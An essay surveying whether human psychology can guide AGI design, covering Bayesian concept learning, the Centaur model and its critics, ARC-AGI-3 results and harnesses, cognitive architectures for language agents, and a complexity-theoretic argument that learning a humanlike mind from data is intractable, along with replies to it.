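The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum studied this with a number game. A computer has a secret rule that picks out some of the numbers from 1 to 100. The player sees a few random examples that fit the rule and then has to judge which other numbers fit it. Suppose the rule is either "even numbers", of which there are 50, or "powers of two from 2 to 64", of which there are six. Even numbers are the more natural idea, so give them a prior of 95 percent. If the rule is "even numbers", the chance that a random example will be 16 is 1 in 50. If the rule is "powers of two", it is 1 in 6. After one example, the two products of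 prior and likelihood are:

Even numbers: 0.95 × 1/50 = 0.0190

Powers of two: 0.05 × 1/6 = 0.0083

Dividing each by their total gives 70 percent and 30 percent. Each further example multiplies the products by 1/50 and 1/6 again:

| Examples seen | Even numbers | Powers of two |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 5% |
| 16 | 70% | 30% |
| 16, 8 | 21% | 79% |
| 16, 8, 2, 64 | 0.4% | 99.6% |

All four examples are even, but four even numbers chosen at random would be unlikely to all be powers of two. The model therefore predicts that people will think 20 quite likely to fit the rule after seeing one example, but very unlikely after seeing four. Tenenbaum found much the same change in real players, whose judgments were vague after one number and nearly all-or-nothing after a few well-chosen ones.

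The model explains why people can learn a concept from a few examples, which the activation equation does not. But it does not predict how long they will take. Nobody can check every possible concept, so if people reason this way, they presumably use some approximation. The modeller also has a lot of freedom to choose the hypotheses and priors. With a prior of 50 percent for each rule, the model would already favour powers of two by about eight to one after a single example. The results are more convincing when researchers measure the priors separately, or use the same ones to predict behaviour in several experiments.

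### Centaur

Centaur is a neural network trained on human choices. To build it, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*) started with Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta language model already trained on a vast amount of text. They then trained it on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments that they had rewritten as plain text. The collection contains about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in tasks such as gambling, remembering and sorting things into categories.

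Each text describes one person's whole session, including the instructions, what the person saw and what they chose. Training adjusted the model only for errors in predicting the human responses, not the rest of the text. Binz and colleagues left Llama's parameters unchanged and added new ones equal to 0.15 percent of the original number. Training took about five days on one A100 GPU.

They kept back a tenth of the participants for testing and compared Centaur with the original Llama and with 14 established cognitive and statistical models, each designed for a particular kind of task. Their measure was negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model gives higher probability to what people actually chose. Guessing evenly between two options scores 0.69. These are some of the results:

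| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Two-step task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Gambling task with a third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

Centaur's score for new participants corresponds to giving the actual choice a probability of about 64 percent, compared with 57 percent for the specialised models. It beat those models in all but one of the experiments where they were compared.

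The remaining tests used experiments that were not in the training data. One replaced the rockets of the two-step task with magic carpets. Another was a gambling task with three options, while the closest tasks in Psych-101 had two. Centaur did well on both, but the table overstates Centaur's advantage on the gambling task. The specialised model scored 0.98 there, little better than the 1.10 expected from guessing evenly among three options. Its parameters came from a two-option task, and fitting them to the new task would probably have improved its score. The logical reasoning test was less like anything in Psych-101, and Centaur's lead over Llama there suggests that it had learned something general about how people answer questions in experiments.

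Centaur also did well when Binz and colleagues let it play the two-step task by itself, feeding its own choices back to it. Some runs were model-free, some model-based and some mixed, much as with human players. Centaur's uncertainty about each choice helped predict how long people took to choose, and was a better predictor than the other models' uncertainty.

### Prediction without explanation

Many cognitive scientists doubt that Centaur is a model of cognition. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (Liu and Ding, 2025) tested whether it understands its instructions by changing the multiple-choice questions so that the instruction was to choose option A. According to Neuroscience News, Centaur kept choosing the answers that had been correct in the original task. In Live Science, Nai Ding compared it to a student who has learned tricks for an exam without understanding the material.

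The result especially weakens the evidence from the magic-carpet test. The new story had the same structure as the old one, so Centaur could have succeeded by following the pattern of choices and rewards while ignoring the story. Its success on logical reasoning is harder to explain this way, but the improvement there was proportionally smaller.

*Centaur: A model without a theory* makes the related criticism that Centaur lacks the most basic limits of the human mind, and so behaves in wildly implausible ways when researchers change an experiment slightly or give it absurd instructions. Da Pelo and colleagues give the example of working memory, where people can keep only three or four items, while Centaur has access to the entire session. Centaur also does not learn during an experiment the way people are thought to, since its parameters stay fixed.

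*Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) raises a deeper objection, arguing that a theory of the mind must rule some things out. For example, ACT-R cannot produce a memory that gets easier to recall the longer it goes unused, because every term in the activation equation shrinks with time. If experiments showed that people had such memories, ACT-R would be wrong. Centaur's design does not rule them out. If it were trained on data from imaginary people whose memories improved with disuse, it would probably learn to predict them.

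Binz and colleagues partly answer Orr and colleagues' point. In a set of economic games, Centaur predicted human responses with 64 percent accuracy, but its accuracy was only 35 percent for an artificial agent with matched statistics. The trained model therefore fits people better than it fits at least one other kind of player. But this better fit comes from its training data, while Orr and colleagues' point is about the design.

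Critics also object to Centaur's size. Llama, the language model it is built on, has about 7,000 parameters for every choice in Psych-101, the dataset used to train Centaur. Most of those parameters did not change during that training, so the ratio overstates the problem, but the 105 million or so that Binz and colleagues added still outnumber the choices by ten to one. Testing on new participants guards against simple memorisation, but it does not make the parameters easier to understand.

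Da Pelo and colleagues question whether Centaur's success shows anything special about its training. They gave other language models information about the two-step task, without training them on human choices, and report that these models predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did. But they estimated each model's probabilities from repeated responses, while Binz and colleagues read Centaur's directly, and Da Pelo and colleagues accept that the comparison is only descriptive. They also doubt the claim that training made Centaur more brain-like. Its internal activity predicted brain scans better than Llama's did, but two systems can respond to the same features of a task and still process them differently.

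The best defence of Centaur is that it can help researchers find explanations even if it is not itself an explanation. Binz and colleagues demonstrated this with an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing which of four experts, some more reliable than others, had approved each one. They used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to generate a hypothesis about how people were deciding. Its output was that people choose the product with more approvals and use the most reliable expert to break ties.

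This rule beat the three in the original study but still predicted people's choices much less well than Centaur. Binz and colleagues looked at the choices that only Centaur had predicted. In these, people had followed a more reliable expert even though the other product had more approvals. They then replaced the strict tie-break with a weighted average of the two strategies, and this simple formula fitted the choices as well as Centaur did (71.7 against 72.5 on a measure where lower is better).

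*Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) takes a similar view, accepting that models such as Centaur are hard to interpret in exchange for predictions that carry over to new tasks. The formula for choosing products is an explanation, but it covers only one small task. Repeating the process for every experiment in Psych-101 could produce 160 separate formulas, and someone would still have to work out what they have in common. This is close to the situation Newell complained about in 1973.

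## Whether human psychology can guide the design of general intelligence

The case for cognitive modelling as a route to AGI, like the case for copying the brain, starts from the fact that people prove general intelligence is possible. Experiments can reveal how people perceive, remember, reason and learn. Engineers can turn those findings into a program without reproducing the biology, since the same mental ability can probably exist in different physical materials. A mind's procedures should also be much simpler to describe than its 86 billion neurons, so modelling cognition should be a shorter route than copying the brain.

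The argument allows for other routes to AGI, but it assumes that experiments can reveal how people think in enough detail to guide a design, and that designs based on those findings can keep up with designs that don't use them. Critics have challenged both assumptions.

### Newell's case for a unified theory

In 1973, Allen Newell worried that psychologists' small findings would never add up to a theory of the mind. In *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990), he proposed that they look for a single set of mechanisms that could explain all of cognition, and offered Soar as a candidate. One of his reasons was that a mind is a single system. Someone who reads a question, remembers a fact and types the answer uses the same memory and the same control of action throughout, so separate theories of reading, remembering and typing will have to fit together eventually.

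Newell also thought that a unified theory would be harder to adjust to fit the data. Psychologists who write separate models of 20 tasks, each with five free parameters, have 100 numbers to tune. If a single architecture instead uses the same 30 parameter values for all 20 tasks, a change that improves the fit on one task may worsen it on another.

A unified theory is closer to a design for AGI than a collection of small models, because it has to specify how the parts work together. But Newell's argument is about what makes a good theory of the mind. A program could fit human data on all 20 tasks and still be unable to do a twenty-first until someone added the knowledge it needed.

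### The ingredients of human learning

Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016), in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, gave engineers a more specific guide. They compared people with the Deep Q-Network (DQN), a neural network that learned to play 49 Atari video games from the pixels and the score. It reached human level or better on 29 of them but did badly at Frostbite, in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. After about 924 hours of play, its score was less than a tenth of that of a professional gamer who had practised for two hours. Later versions came close to the gamer's score but still needed hundreds of hours. Two of the researchers watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube and beat the gamer's average within 20 minutes.

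People can also change their goals. Someone who has learned Frostbite can immediately try to get the lowest possible score, or to beat a friend by just a few points. The DQN would need retraining for each new goal.

Lake and colleagues explain the difference by listing what people bring to a new task, starting with intuitive physics. By about two months, infants expect objects to be solid, to go on existing and to move along smooth paths. Adults seem to have something like the physics engine of a video game. To judge whether a tower of blocks will fall, they build a rough mental model of it and simulate what will happen. The same model can predict what would happen if someone bumped the table or if half the blocks were lead. By contrast, a network that learned to judge towers of two to four blocks needed at least 100,000 training scenes and could predict only whether the towers would fall.

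Intuitive psychology is the ability to explain behaviour by goals and beliefs. If one person stops another from reaching a box, the first seems to be getting in the way. But if the box contains something dangerous and only the first person knows it, the same action protects the other person. A rule such as "blocking is bad" would need many exceptions, while reasoning about what each person wants and knows covers both cases.

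The other ingredients concern learning. People build causal models, which represent what produces their observations, not just which observations occur together. They use compositionality, making new ideas from familiar parts. They also learn to learn, so experience with earlier tasks makes new ones easier.

A reviewer objected that the comparison with the DQN was unfair, because the human player had years of experience and the network started from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed and said this was their point. They claimed that a machine needs the ingredients to learn as people do, but did not insist that engineers build them in. That makes their claim easier to defend but less useful as a guide to design, because if ordinary training produces intuitive physics, an engineer needs the list of ingredients only to check the result.

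### What behaviour leaves open

Different mental processes can produce the same behaviour, so experiments may not reveal which one people use. John Anderson, who later developed ACT-R, made the classic argument for this in *Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* (1978). Psychologists at the time were debating whether mental images are like pictures or like lists of statements. In one experiment, people judged whether two drawings showed the same object from different angles, and took about one extra second for every 60 degrees of rotation between them.

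That is consistent with people turning pictures in their heads at 60 degrees a second, but also with the mind storing the position of each corner as numbers and recalculating them in steps of one degree, each taking a sixtieth of a second. Both theories predict two extra seconds for a rotation of 120 degrees.

Anderson showed that this problem is general. Let P be a process that works on one kind of representation, and let f translate that representation into another kind without losing anything. A process P′ on the second kind can then copy P exactly:

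P′ = f P f⁻¹

P′ translates back into the first representation, applies the original process and translates the result forward. To match the timing as well, a theorist may have to assume that the translations are very fast, and critics thought this assumption made the copy contrived. Anderson concluded that psychologists could not establish whether mental images are pictures or statements without decisive physiological evidence.

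The problem is less serious for an engineer than for a psychologist, because an engineer could use either of two designs that behaved alike in every situation. But experiments cover only a few situations, and two programs that match people equally well in the laboratory may differ greatly on harder problems. Better experiments can narrow the choice. The two-step task with rockets and aliens, for example, distinguishes two kinds of learning that look the same in simpler tasks, though it still leaves most of a design unspecified.

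### Learned content and the learning algorithm

Steven Byrnes has pointed out that psychological data also mix the effects of a learning algorithm, the knowledge it has produced so far, and responses that evolution hardwired. Experiments on adults mostly reveal learned knowledge (a study of how adults do long division, for instance, reveals a lot about what their schools taught). Byrnes thinks that experiments on infants mostly reveal hardwired behaviour. But a builder of AGI most wants the learning algorithm.

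Byrnes still sees a use for psychology. In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, he puts most hope in researchers who combine it with neuroscience and a sense of what useful algorithms look like, and who don't try to explain every neural spike.

The alternative, "mind-inspired" AI, relies much less on neuroscience. Psychologists would first work out what each mental ability does, then design experiments to expose people's shortcuts, search strategies and learning curves, and perhaps use brain imaging later. Byrnes has not seen a compelling example of anyone getting from psychology to an algorithm without considering how the brain is built.

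A few studies come close to inferring a learning algorithm from human behaviour. Jain and colleagues (2021) gave people planning problems in which they clicked to reveal rewards, and used the clicks to infer how people planned and how their strategies changed with practice. In *A theory of learning to infer* (2020), Dasgupta and colleagues tried to explain why people sometimes neglect what they already knew and at other times neglect new evidence. They proposed that the mind learns a shortcut from questions to approximate answers, which works best for the kinds of question it meets most often. *Gibbs Sampling with People* (2020) is a weaker example. It turned an existing statistical algorithm into an experiment in which people repeatedly adjust one feature of an image or sound, and the results mostly show what people associate with what.

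The best example of psychology guiding AI design is an older one, temporal-difference learning. It improves a prediction by comparing it with a later, better-informed one, so a learner does not have to wait for the final outcome. Rich Sutton and Andrew Barto developed it partly from psychologists' work on how animals learn, and the DQN used a version of it. Psychology can therefore supply a learning algorithm that matters to AI, though it has rarely done so. Sutton later wrote the best-known argument against building human knowledge into machines.

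### Sutton's argument from computation

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) found a recurring pattern in 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a problem into their systems, which helps at first. Progress then levels off, and a more general method that uses far more computation eventually overtakes theirs. This happens because the cost of computation keeps falling, much faster than human knowledge of a problem grows.

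The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand chess. Much the same happened in Go 20 years later, when programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, and deep learning later beat the earlier statistical methods.

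Sutton concludes that modelling machines on researchers' beliefs about their own minds eventually fails. He warns against building in simple ways of thinking about space, objects and multiple agents, which cover much of what Lake and colleagues mean by intuitive physics and psychology. But he wants to build in general methods for discovering such things, so his argument leaves room for learning to learn.

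The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *A Better Lesson* that human ingenuity had only moved elsewhere. People designed convolutional networks to recognise an object anywhere in a picture, and they still choose the training data and write the labels. Brooks also thought that the cost of computation made Sutton's approach unsustainable, and noted that a self-driving car's computers drew about 2,500 watts while a brain needs 20. Transformers have since done well at vision with less built-in structure, which somewhat weakens his example of convolutional networks. His broader point about ingenuity holds up better, since the sixfold yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency that Ho and colleagues estimated did not come from cheaper chips.

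Trask's *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson* interprets Sutton as suggesting that machines should learn everything from scratch, which would mean repeating the work of evolution. That might take more than 10^50 operations, compared with about 10^26 to train a current model. Language models avoid this by learning from text, which contains much of what people have already worked out.

Neither reply gives much support to cognitive modelling. Brooks defends engineers' ingenuity, which need not involve psychology. Trask argues that machines can inherit human knowledge, but they do so from ordinary writing, which nobody first has to turn into a theory of the mind.

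### Learning unfamiliar games

Sutton's examples are from 2019 or earlier, and he chose them to support his case. The ARC-AGI tests, which the AI researcher François Chollet created to measure how efficiently a system learns new skills, provide newer evidence. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other and apply it to a new grid.

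*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, recounts that the winner of the first competition in 2020 solved about 20 percent of the puzzles by searching through combinations of handwritten operations. Similar programs dominated for three more years. In 2024, neural networks that trained further on each puzzle's examples reached 53.5 percent. The second version, released in 2025, has harder puzzles, and the best entry in that year's competition scored 24 percent. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8 percent on the second version, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The foundation suspects that developers had trained earlier models on huge numbers of similar puzzles. Gemini 3 Deep Think, for example, used the test's numbering of colours even though the prompt didn't include it.

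ARC-AGI-3 is harder to prepare for in this way. It consists of new video games on a 64-by-64 grid, with no instructions or stated goal. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with humans. Humans can solve every game, while the best AI systems scored under 1 percent in March 2026.

Scores then rose quickly, but they depend on the harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that this is the software around a model, which controls its tools and what it remembers. In the standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. OpenAI's adapted harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and compresses long histories. The table combines figures from The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's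 *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and two posts by Mowshowitz from November 2026, the one on Astra and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*:

| Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| Best model in March 2026 | under 1% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | – |

With the adapted harness, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the typical person on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead in action efficiency even after machines could finish the games. It does not regard the result as proof of AGI, because the games are small and predictable and have definite goals. But the result reverses the contrast that Lake and colleagues drew with Frostbite. Like the human gamer in that comparison, Astra starts a new game with extensive prior learning.

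Cognitive architectures have no comparable record with unfamiliar tasks, because someone usually has to write the rules for each task. *NL2GenSym* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) notes that writing them is slow work for experts, and even less practical when the task is so new that nobody has the relevant knowledge.

Psychology did help shape the test. The designers limited the games to what developmental psychologists call core knowledge: that objects persist and collide, that shapes have insides and outsides, that things fall and bounce, and that some objects pursue goals. This is close to Lake and colleagues' intuitive physics and psychology. The best-performing systems are now general-purpose networks, which learned most of this knowledge in training.

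### Ingredients that appeared through training

Astra's notes on the games suggest that it also builds causal models. ARC Prize found that Astra invented a compact notation for each game to record where things were, how they interacted and which changes to make in what order. One plan reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are the colours of two mechanisms. Such plans are also compositional, because they combine a few simple operations in new ways.

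*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) reviews how much of Brenden Lake and colleagues' 2016 list trained networks can do. It discusses abilities that cognitive scientists once took as evidence that the mind manipulates symbols by explicit rules. Language models now combine ideas that probably never appeared together in their training data, such as a Shakespearean poem that proves there are infinitely many primes. Even GPT-2, from 2019, wrote mostly original sentences, about 67 percent of which had a grammatical structure found nowhere in its training text.

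Neural networks have learned to learn in two ways. Language models acquired some of this ability as a by-product of predicting the next word, and can pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt. In smaller networks, researchers added it deliberately through meta-learning, which means training a network on many small tasks so that it gets better at learning the next one. Some of these networks match both people's successes and their mistakes better than purely symbolic models do. In this case, the idea from psychology was useful for training the network rather than as a part to build into it.

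Trained networks still learn much less efficiently than people overall. Griffiths and colleagues estimate that a person encounters 10 million to 100 million words, while large models train on trillions, at least 10,000 times as many. Models trained on a human amount of text have much weaker language skills. People evidently start with assumptions that help them learn, and identifying them may be the most valuable thing psychology could still contribute.

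Trained systems also became capable without becoming equally humanlike. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026 on 258 psychology experiments that people had also taken, mostly on everyday reasoning. Fit was measured by R², here the share of the variation in people's average answers that a model's average answers account for. The best model reached 0.59 on text experiments and 0.43 on video experiments, while two halves of the human participants agreed with each other at 0.93 and 0.92, respectively.

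Newer and larger models were more humanlike, but their humanlikeness increased much more slowly than their ability in mathematics and coding. If general ability depended on thinking as people do, the two should have risen at more similar rates. The evidence is not conclusive, because many of the experiments have no right answer. For example, a model that disagrees with nearly everyone about who deserves the blame for an accident may be missing something important.

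### Memory and planning in language agents

Developers have deliberately added some humanlike parts to AI systems. A language agent is a language model inside a program that lets it take actions, such as searching the web or running code, and see the results. In *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023), Theodore Sumers and colleagues proposed CoALA, a framework for designing such agents based on ideas from Soar and similar systems. A CoALA agent has a working memory for the current situation and long-term memories for events, facts and skills. In each decision cycle, it proposes actions, evaluates them and carries one out.

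Su (2026), in *Simulating Human Cognition*, describes several designs of this kind. ReAct agents alternate between written reasoning and actions, and Reflexion agents write down what went wrong to improve their next attempt. Su's own system has modules called Planner, Critic, Recaller and Dreamer. A regular "heartbeat" prompts a scheduler to choose among them, so the agent can review a plan before it fails. The scheduler learns from past runs when each module is useful. Su prefers this to the fixed rules of ACT-R and Soar, which he considers too rigid to scale.

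On ARC-AGI-3, the same GPT-6 Astra model's score rose from 62.7 to 99.9 percent when the harness preserved its reasoning and compressed its history. A cognitive architect might have predicted this gain from better memory. But nobody had to fit the memory to data on human forgetting, and it has little in common with ACT-R's activation equation. So far, psychology has suggested useful components for agents, but its detailed theories of how those components work in people have mattered much less.

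### Language models combined with Soar and ACT-R

Some researchers have connected language models to the original architectures. Yuan and colleagues' system has a language model write Soar rules from a description in plain English, runs the rules in Soar, and passes the results to a second model that suggests improvements. On water-jug puzzles, it produced working rules more than 86 percent of the time. The best rules solved the puzzles in about twice the minimum number of decision cycles and roughly a thousandth of the number the baseline methods needed.

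This removes much of the work that has limited Soar, and people can inspect the finished rules. But water-jug puzzles are very simple, and the experiment mainly shows that a language model can help Soar. It offers less evidence for the reverse, although smaller models did outperform larger ones with the system's help.

*Evaluating LLM Translation for Prompt-Enhanced ACT-R and Soar Models* (Ganeriwala, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ChatGPT could translate a simple counting model between the two architectures, with six attempts in each direction. The initial syntax error rate was 67 percent from ACT-R to Soar and 72 percent from Soar to ACT-R. All the translations worked after people corrected them, usually in two or three rounds. The study used old versions of ChatGPT (3.5 and 4o), so current models would probably need less help. A harder test of the hybrid approach would be to run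 a current model on the ARC-AGI-3 games with and without Soar, and see whether the architecture adds anything that a good memory does not.

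## The proof that learning a human-like mind from data is intractable

Training has made neural networks far more general, but some cognitive scientists say they can prove that it will not produce a mind like ours. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept that thinking may be a kind of computation that a machine could in principle perform. But they argue that finding the right program by learning from human behaviour is intractable, meaning that the time and data required grow so fast that no realistic amount would be enough. They conclude that nobody will build AGI this way in the next few decades. Their argument is weakest where it applies the mathematical result to human beings.

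### NP-hardness

Computer scientists judge how hard a problem is by how fast the number of steps needed to solve it grows with the size of the input, n. When n is 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰. A problem counts as tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of n.

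The best-known problem that seems to have no such method is 3-SAT. It can be described as a row of switches and a list of rules such as "A on, or B off, or C on". Each rule names three switches, at least one of which must be in the stated position. The problem is whether any setting of the switches satisfies all the rules. Ten switches have 1,024 settings, but 300 have about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

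A good setting may be hard to find but is easy to check. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would yield one for every problem in NP. 3-SAT is NP-hard. Mathematicians usually prove that another problem is NP-hard by finding a reduction, an efficient way to translate a known NP-hard problem into the new one. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem. Most computer scientists think none exists, but this question, known as P versus NP, is still open.

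### The AI-by-Learning problem

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works in ideal conditions. Ingenia can collect samples of what people do in different situations, without errors or bias, and can use any learning method, including those not yet invented. The argument assumes that human behaviour comes from a computation, so a suitable program exists. The only restriction on the program is a maximum size, K, which represents the memory available to Ingenia.

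The task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program of size K or less for an algorithm A that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation described in at most n bits, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours that people might show in that situation. Random guessing succeeds at a rate of |B_s|/|B|. The algorithm has to beat that rate by ε(n), and Ingenia's method has to find such an algorithm with probability at least δ(n). Both ε(n) and δ(n) can be tiny, as long as they shrink no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n.

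For example, if there are 16 possible behaviours and a person might show any of four, guessing succeeds 25 percent of the time. If n is 1,000 and both quantities equal 1/n, the algorithm needs to succeed only 25.1 percent of the time, and the method needs to find such an algorithm only once in a thousand attempts. Van Rooij and colleagues deliberately make the task this easy. They reason that if even this is intractable, making a convincing copy of a human mind from messy real data must be harder still.

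### How the proof works

The proof uses an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives samples that each consist of a string of n bits, x, and a one-bit label, y. The solver also gets a size limit, k, and a guarantee that one of two things is true:

- **Perfect:** some efficient program of size k or less predicts y from x every time.
- **Chance:** no program of size k or less, however slow, predicts y with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−α)), where α is a constant between 0 and 1.

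When n is 1,000 and α is 0.1, the extra term is about 1 in 10¹⁵¹, so the second case is practically a coin flip. Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, proved that telling the two cases apart is NP-hard, even though it sounds easy. The reduction uses random functions to disguise the labels. In the second case, predicting the labels would require knowing more of these functions than a small program can store.

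Now suppose that Ingenia has a polynomial-time method for AI-by-Learning. Van Rooij and colleagues show that anyone could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Treat each x as a situation and each y as human behaviour, set K equal to k, and run Ingenia's method on the samples.
2. Test the program it produces on fresh samples.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the program with the best score.
4. If that program clearly does better than a coin, answer "perfect". Otherwise, answer "chance".

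In the perfect case, a good program exists, so Ingenia's method will eventually find one that does noticeably better than a coin flip. In the chance case, no program within the size limit can do so. If the method succeeds once in a thousand attempts and gives an advantage of 0.1 percentage points, then 10,000 attempts will almost certainly include a success, and testing each resulting program on 100 million samples is enough to detect it. The numbers of attempts and samples needed are large, but they grow only polynomially with n. Ingenia's method would therefore solve an NP-hard problem in polynomial time. If no method can do that, even one that makes random choices, then Ingenia's method cannot exist.

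### The importance of the size limit

Hirahara points out that in the hard cases, a simple kind of rule fits the samples, such as "y is 1 if an odd number of the first, fourth and ninth bits are 1". Finding such a rule is easy with Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving simultaneous linear equations. The hard part is deciding whether a much shorter program could do the same job. This makes the hard cases look less like the problem facing an AI developer.

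The rule takes about n bits to write down, one for each position to record whether it matters. A size limit slightly above n would therefore make these cases easy, so the hard cases must limit the program to about the length of a single situation's description, or less. Real AI models are far longer than that. At 16 bits per parameter, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model that Centaur is based on takes up about 1.1 trillion bits, while a prompt of 100,000 tokens takes up about 2 million.

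A generous size limit does not make learning easy in general. Hirahara notes that researchers can prove learning hard without a limit, but the proofs assume either that certain kinds of encryption are secure or that certain problems in NP are hard on average and not just in the worst case. Good encryption, for example, should produce outputs that nobody can predict from earlier examples without the key. To apply such a result to AI, someone would have to show that ordinary human behaviour is similarly unpredictable.

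### Decoys and makeism

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the near future is at best a "decoy", which looks human-like in casual tests but behaves differently from people in a huge number of other situations. They think more rigorous testing will always expose the difference. They also conclude that building a mind one ability at a time would not help, because if engineers could efficiently model each ability and join the models together, they would have an efficient way to build the whole.

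This counts against cognitive modelling as an engineering route too. Ingenia may produce the program by any means, so a psychologist who infers it from experiments and writes it by hand faces the same obstacle as a company training a neural network. (Someone copying a brain from scans might not, since Ingenia has only samples of behaviour.)

The other conclusion is that AI should return to its earlier role as a theoretical tool for cognitive science. Van Rooij and colleagues reject what they call "makeism", the belief that people can build cognition and that building it is enough to explain it. They would still use computer science to state theories precisely and work out their consequences, including whether a mind could carry out the proposed computation in a reasonable time. They would also use simulations as thought experiments about whether a mechanism could produce some effect, but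 not as replicas of the mind. Their own proof follows this approach, using the theory of computation to reason about minds without building anything.

In 2026, two of the team, van Rooij and Guest, restated the argument for psychologists in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*. They compare AI models of behaviour to tide tables, which predicted the tides long before anyone could explain them. The comparison gives a good reason not to treat a model such as Centaur as an explanation, and that reason would still hold if engineers could build a perfect imitation of a person. The case for cognitive modelling as a science therefore doesn't depend on the theorem.

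Their claim about AGI is as strong as before, and they predict that the sun will die out before machine learning produces it. However, they accept that AI may imitate people on "well-circumscribed tasks", and limit the theorem to performance across all domains. An early draft said that AI systems "cannot possibly" approximate human behaviour reliably, while the published version says that they cannot realistically do so in a domain-general way. The narrower claim is more plausible but harder to test, because a defender can say that any success was on a well-circumscribed task.

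### The reply from structure

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that the proof would rule out things that machines can already do. Every step still holds if "human behaviour" is replaced with "the correct labels for ImageNet pictures", yet neural networks learned to classify those pictures years ago. The same reasoning would even imply that learning to tell whether a picture is brighter or darker than average grey is intractable.

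The mistake is in the first step of the procedure above. Ingenia needs a method that works on human behaviour, but the proof runs the method on Hirahara's artificial samples. A method could work well on human behaviour and fail on those samples, in which case it would not solve Perfect-vs-Chance and there would be no contradiction. To derive a contradiction, van Rooij and colleagues have to assume a method that works on any distribution of samples that an efficient program could generate. Their theorem shows that such a universal learner is infeasible, but building AGI does not require one.

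Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling a particular switch puzzle hard because the general problem is NP-hard. Suppose every rule in a puzzle happens to involve only two switches:

- A off, or B on
- B off, or C on
- C off, or D off

If A is on, the first rule forces B on, the second forces C on, and the third forces D off, which solves the puzzle. In a larger puzzle, if a chain of forced settings ends in a contradiction, the solver tries the opposite position for the switch that started it. If both positions fail, the puzzle has no solution. If a chain ends without a contradiction, the solver keeps those settings and moves on to the remaining switches. With 300 switches, this takes at most 600 attempts, even though there are 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible settings. These puzzles are special cases of 3-SAT (a rule can name the same switch twice), so a problem can be NP-hard in general but easy in every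 case that someone needs to solve.

Human behaviour is also highly structured. People's chess moves nearly always follow the rules of chess, and their sentences mostly follow a grammar. A learner can exploit such regularities if it has a suitable inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some patterns over others. Convolutional networks learn images well partly because their design suits the structure of natural images. Guerzhoy claims only that van Rooij and colleagues have not ruled out a good enough bias for learning human behaviour, not that one exists or that anyone will find it.

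Children's brains evidently have a suitable bias, which gives some reason for optimism. A defender of the theorem could reply that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to find this bias, but that is a different argument and would need evidence about how hard the search is for engineers.

### Whether people can behave arbitrarily

A better defence of the theorem is that human behaviour has less structure than it seems, because people can follow almost any procedure with pen and paper. Someone could work through a cryptographic hash function by hand, and these functions scramble a message so thoroughly that nobody is likely to learn the rule from inputs and outputs alone. Van Rooij and colleagues come close to this defence when they say that people can compute anything computable, given enough paper.

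Guerzhoy replies that the data may include the person's intermediate steps, which could make the procedure much easier to learn. The data may also contain a program for the procedure, as it does for well-known hash functions. People learn such procedures from instructions, not by guessing them from the results. Removing the instructions and intermediate steps from the data can make learning impossible, but anyone who does so has to explain why this harder problem matters for AGI.

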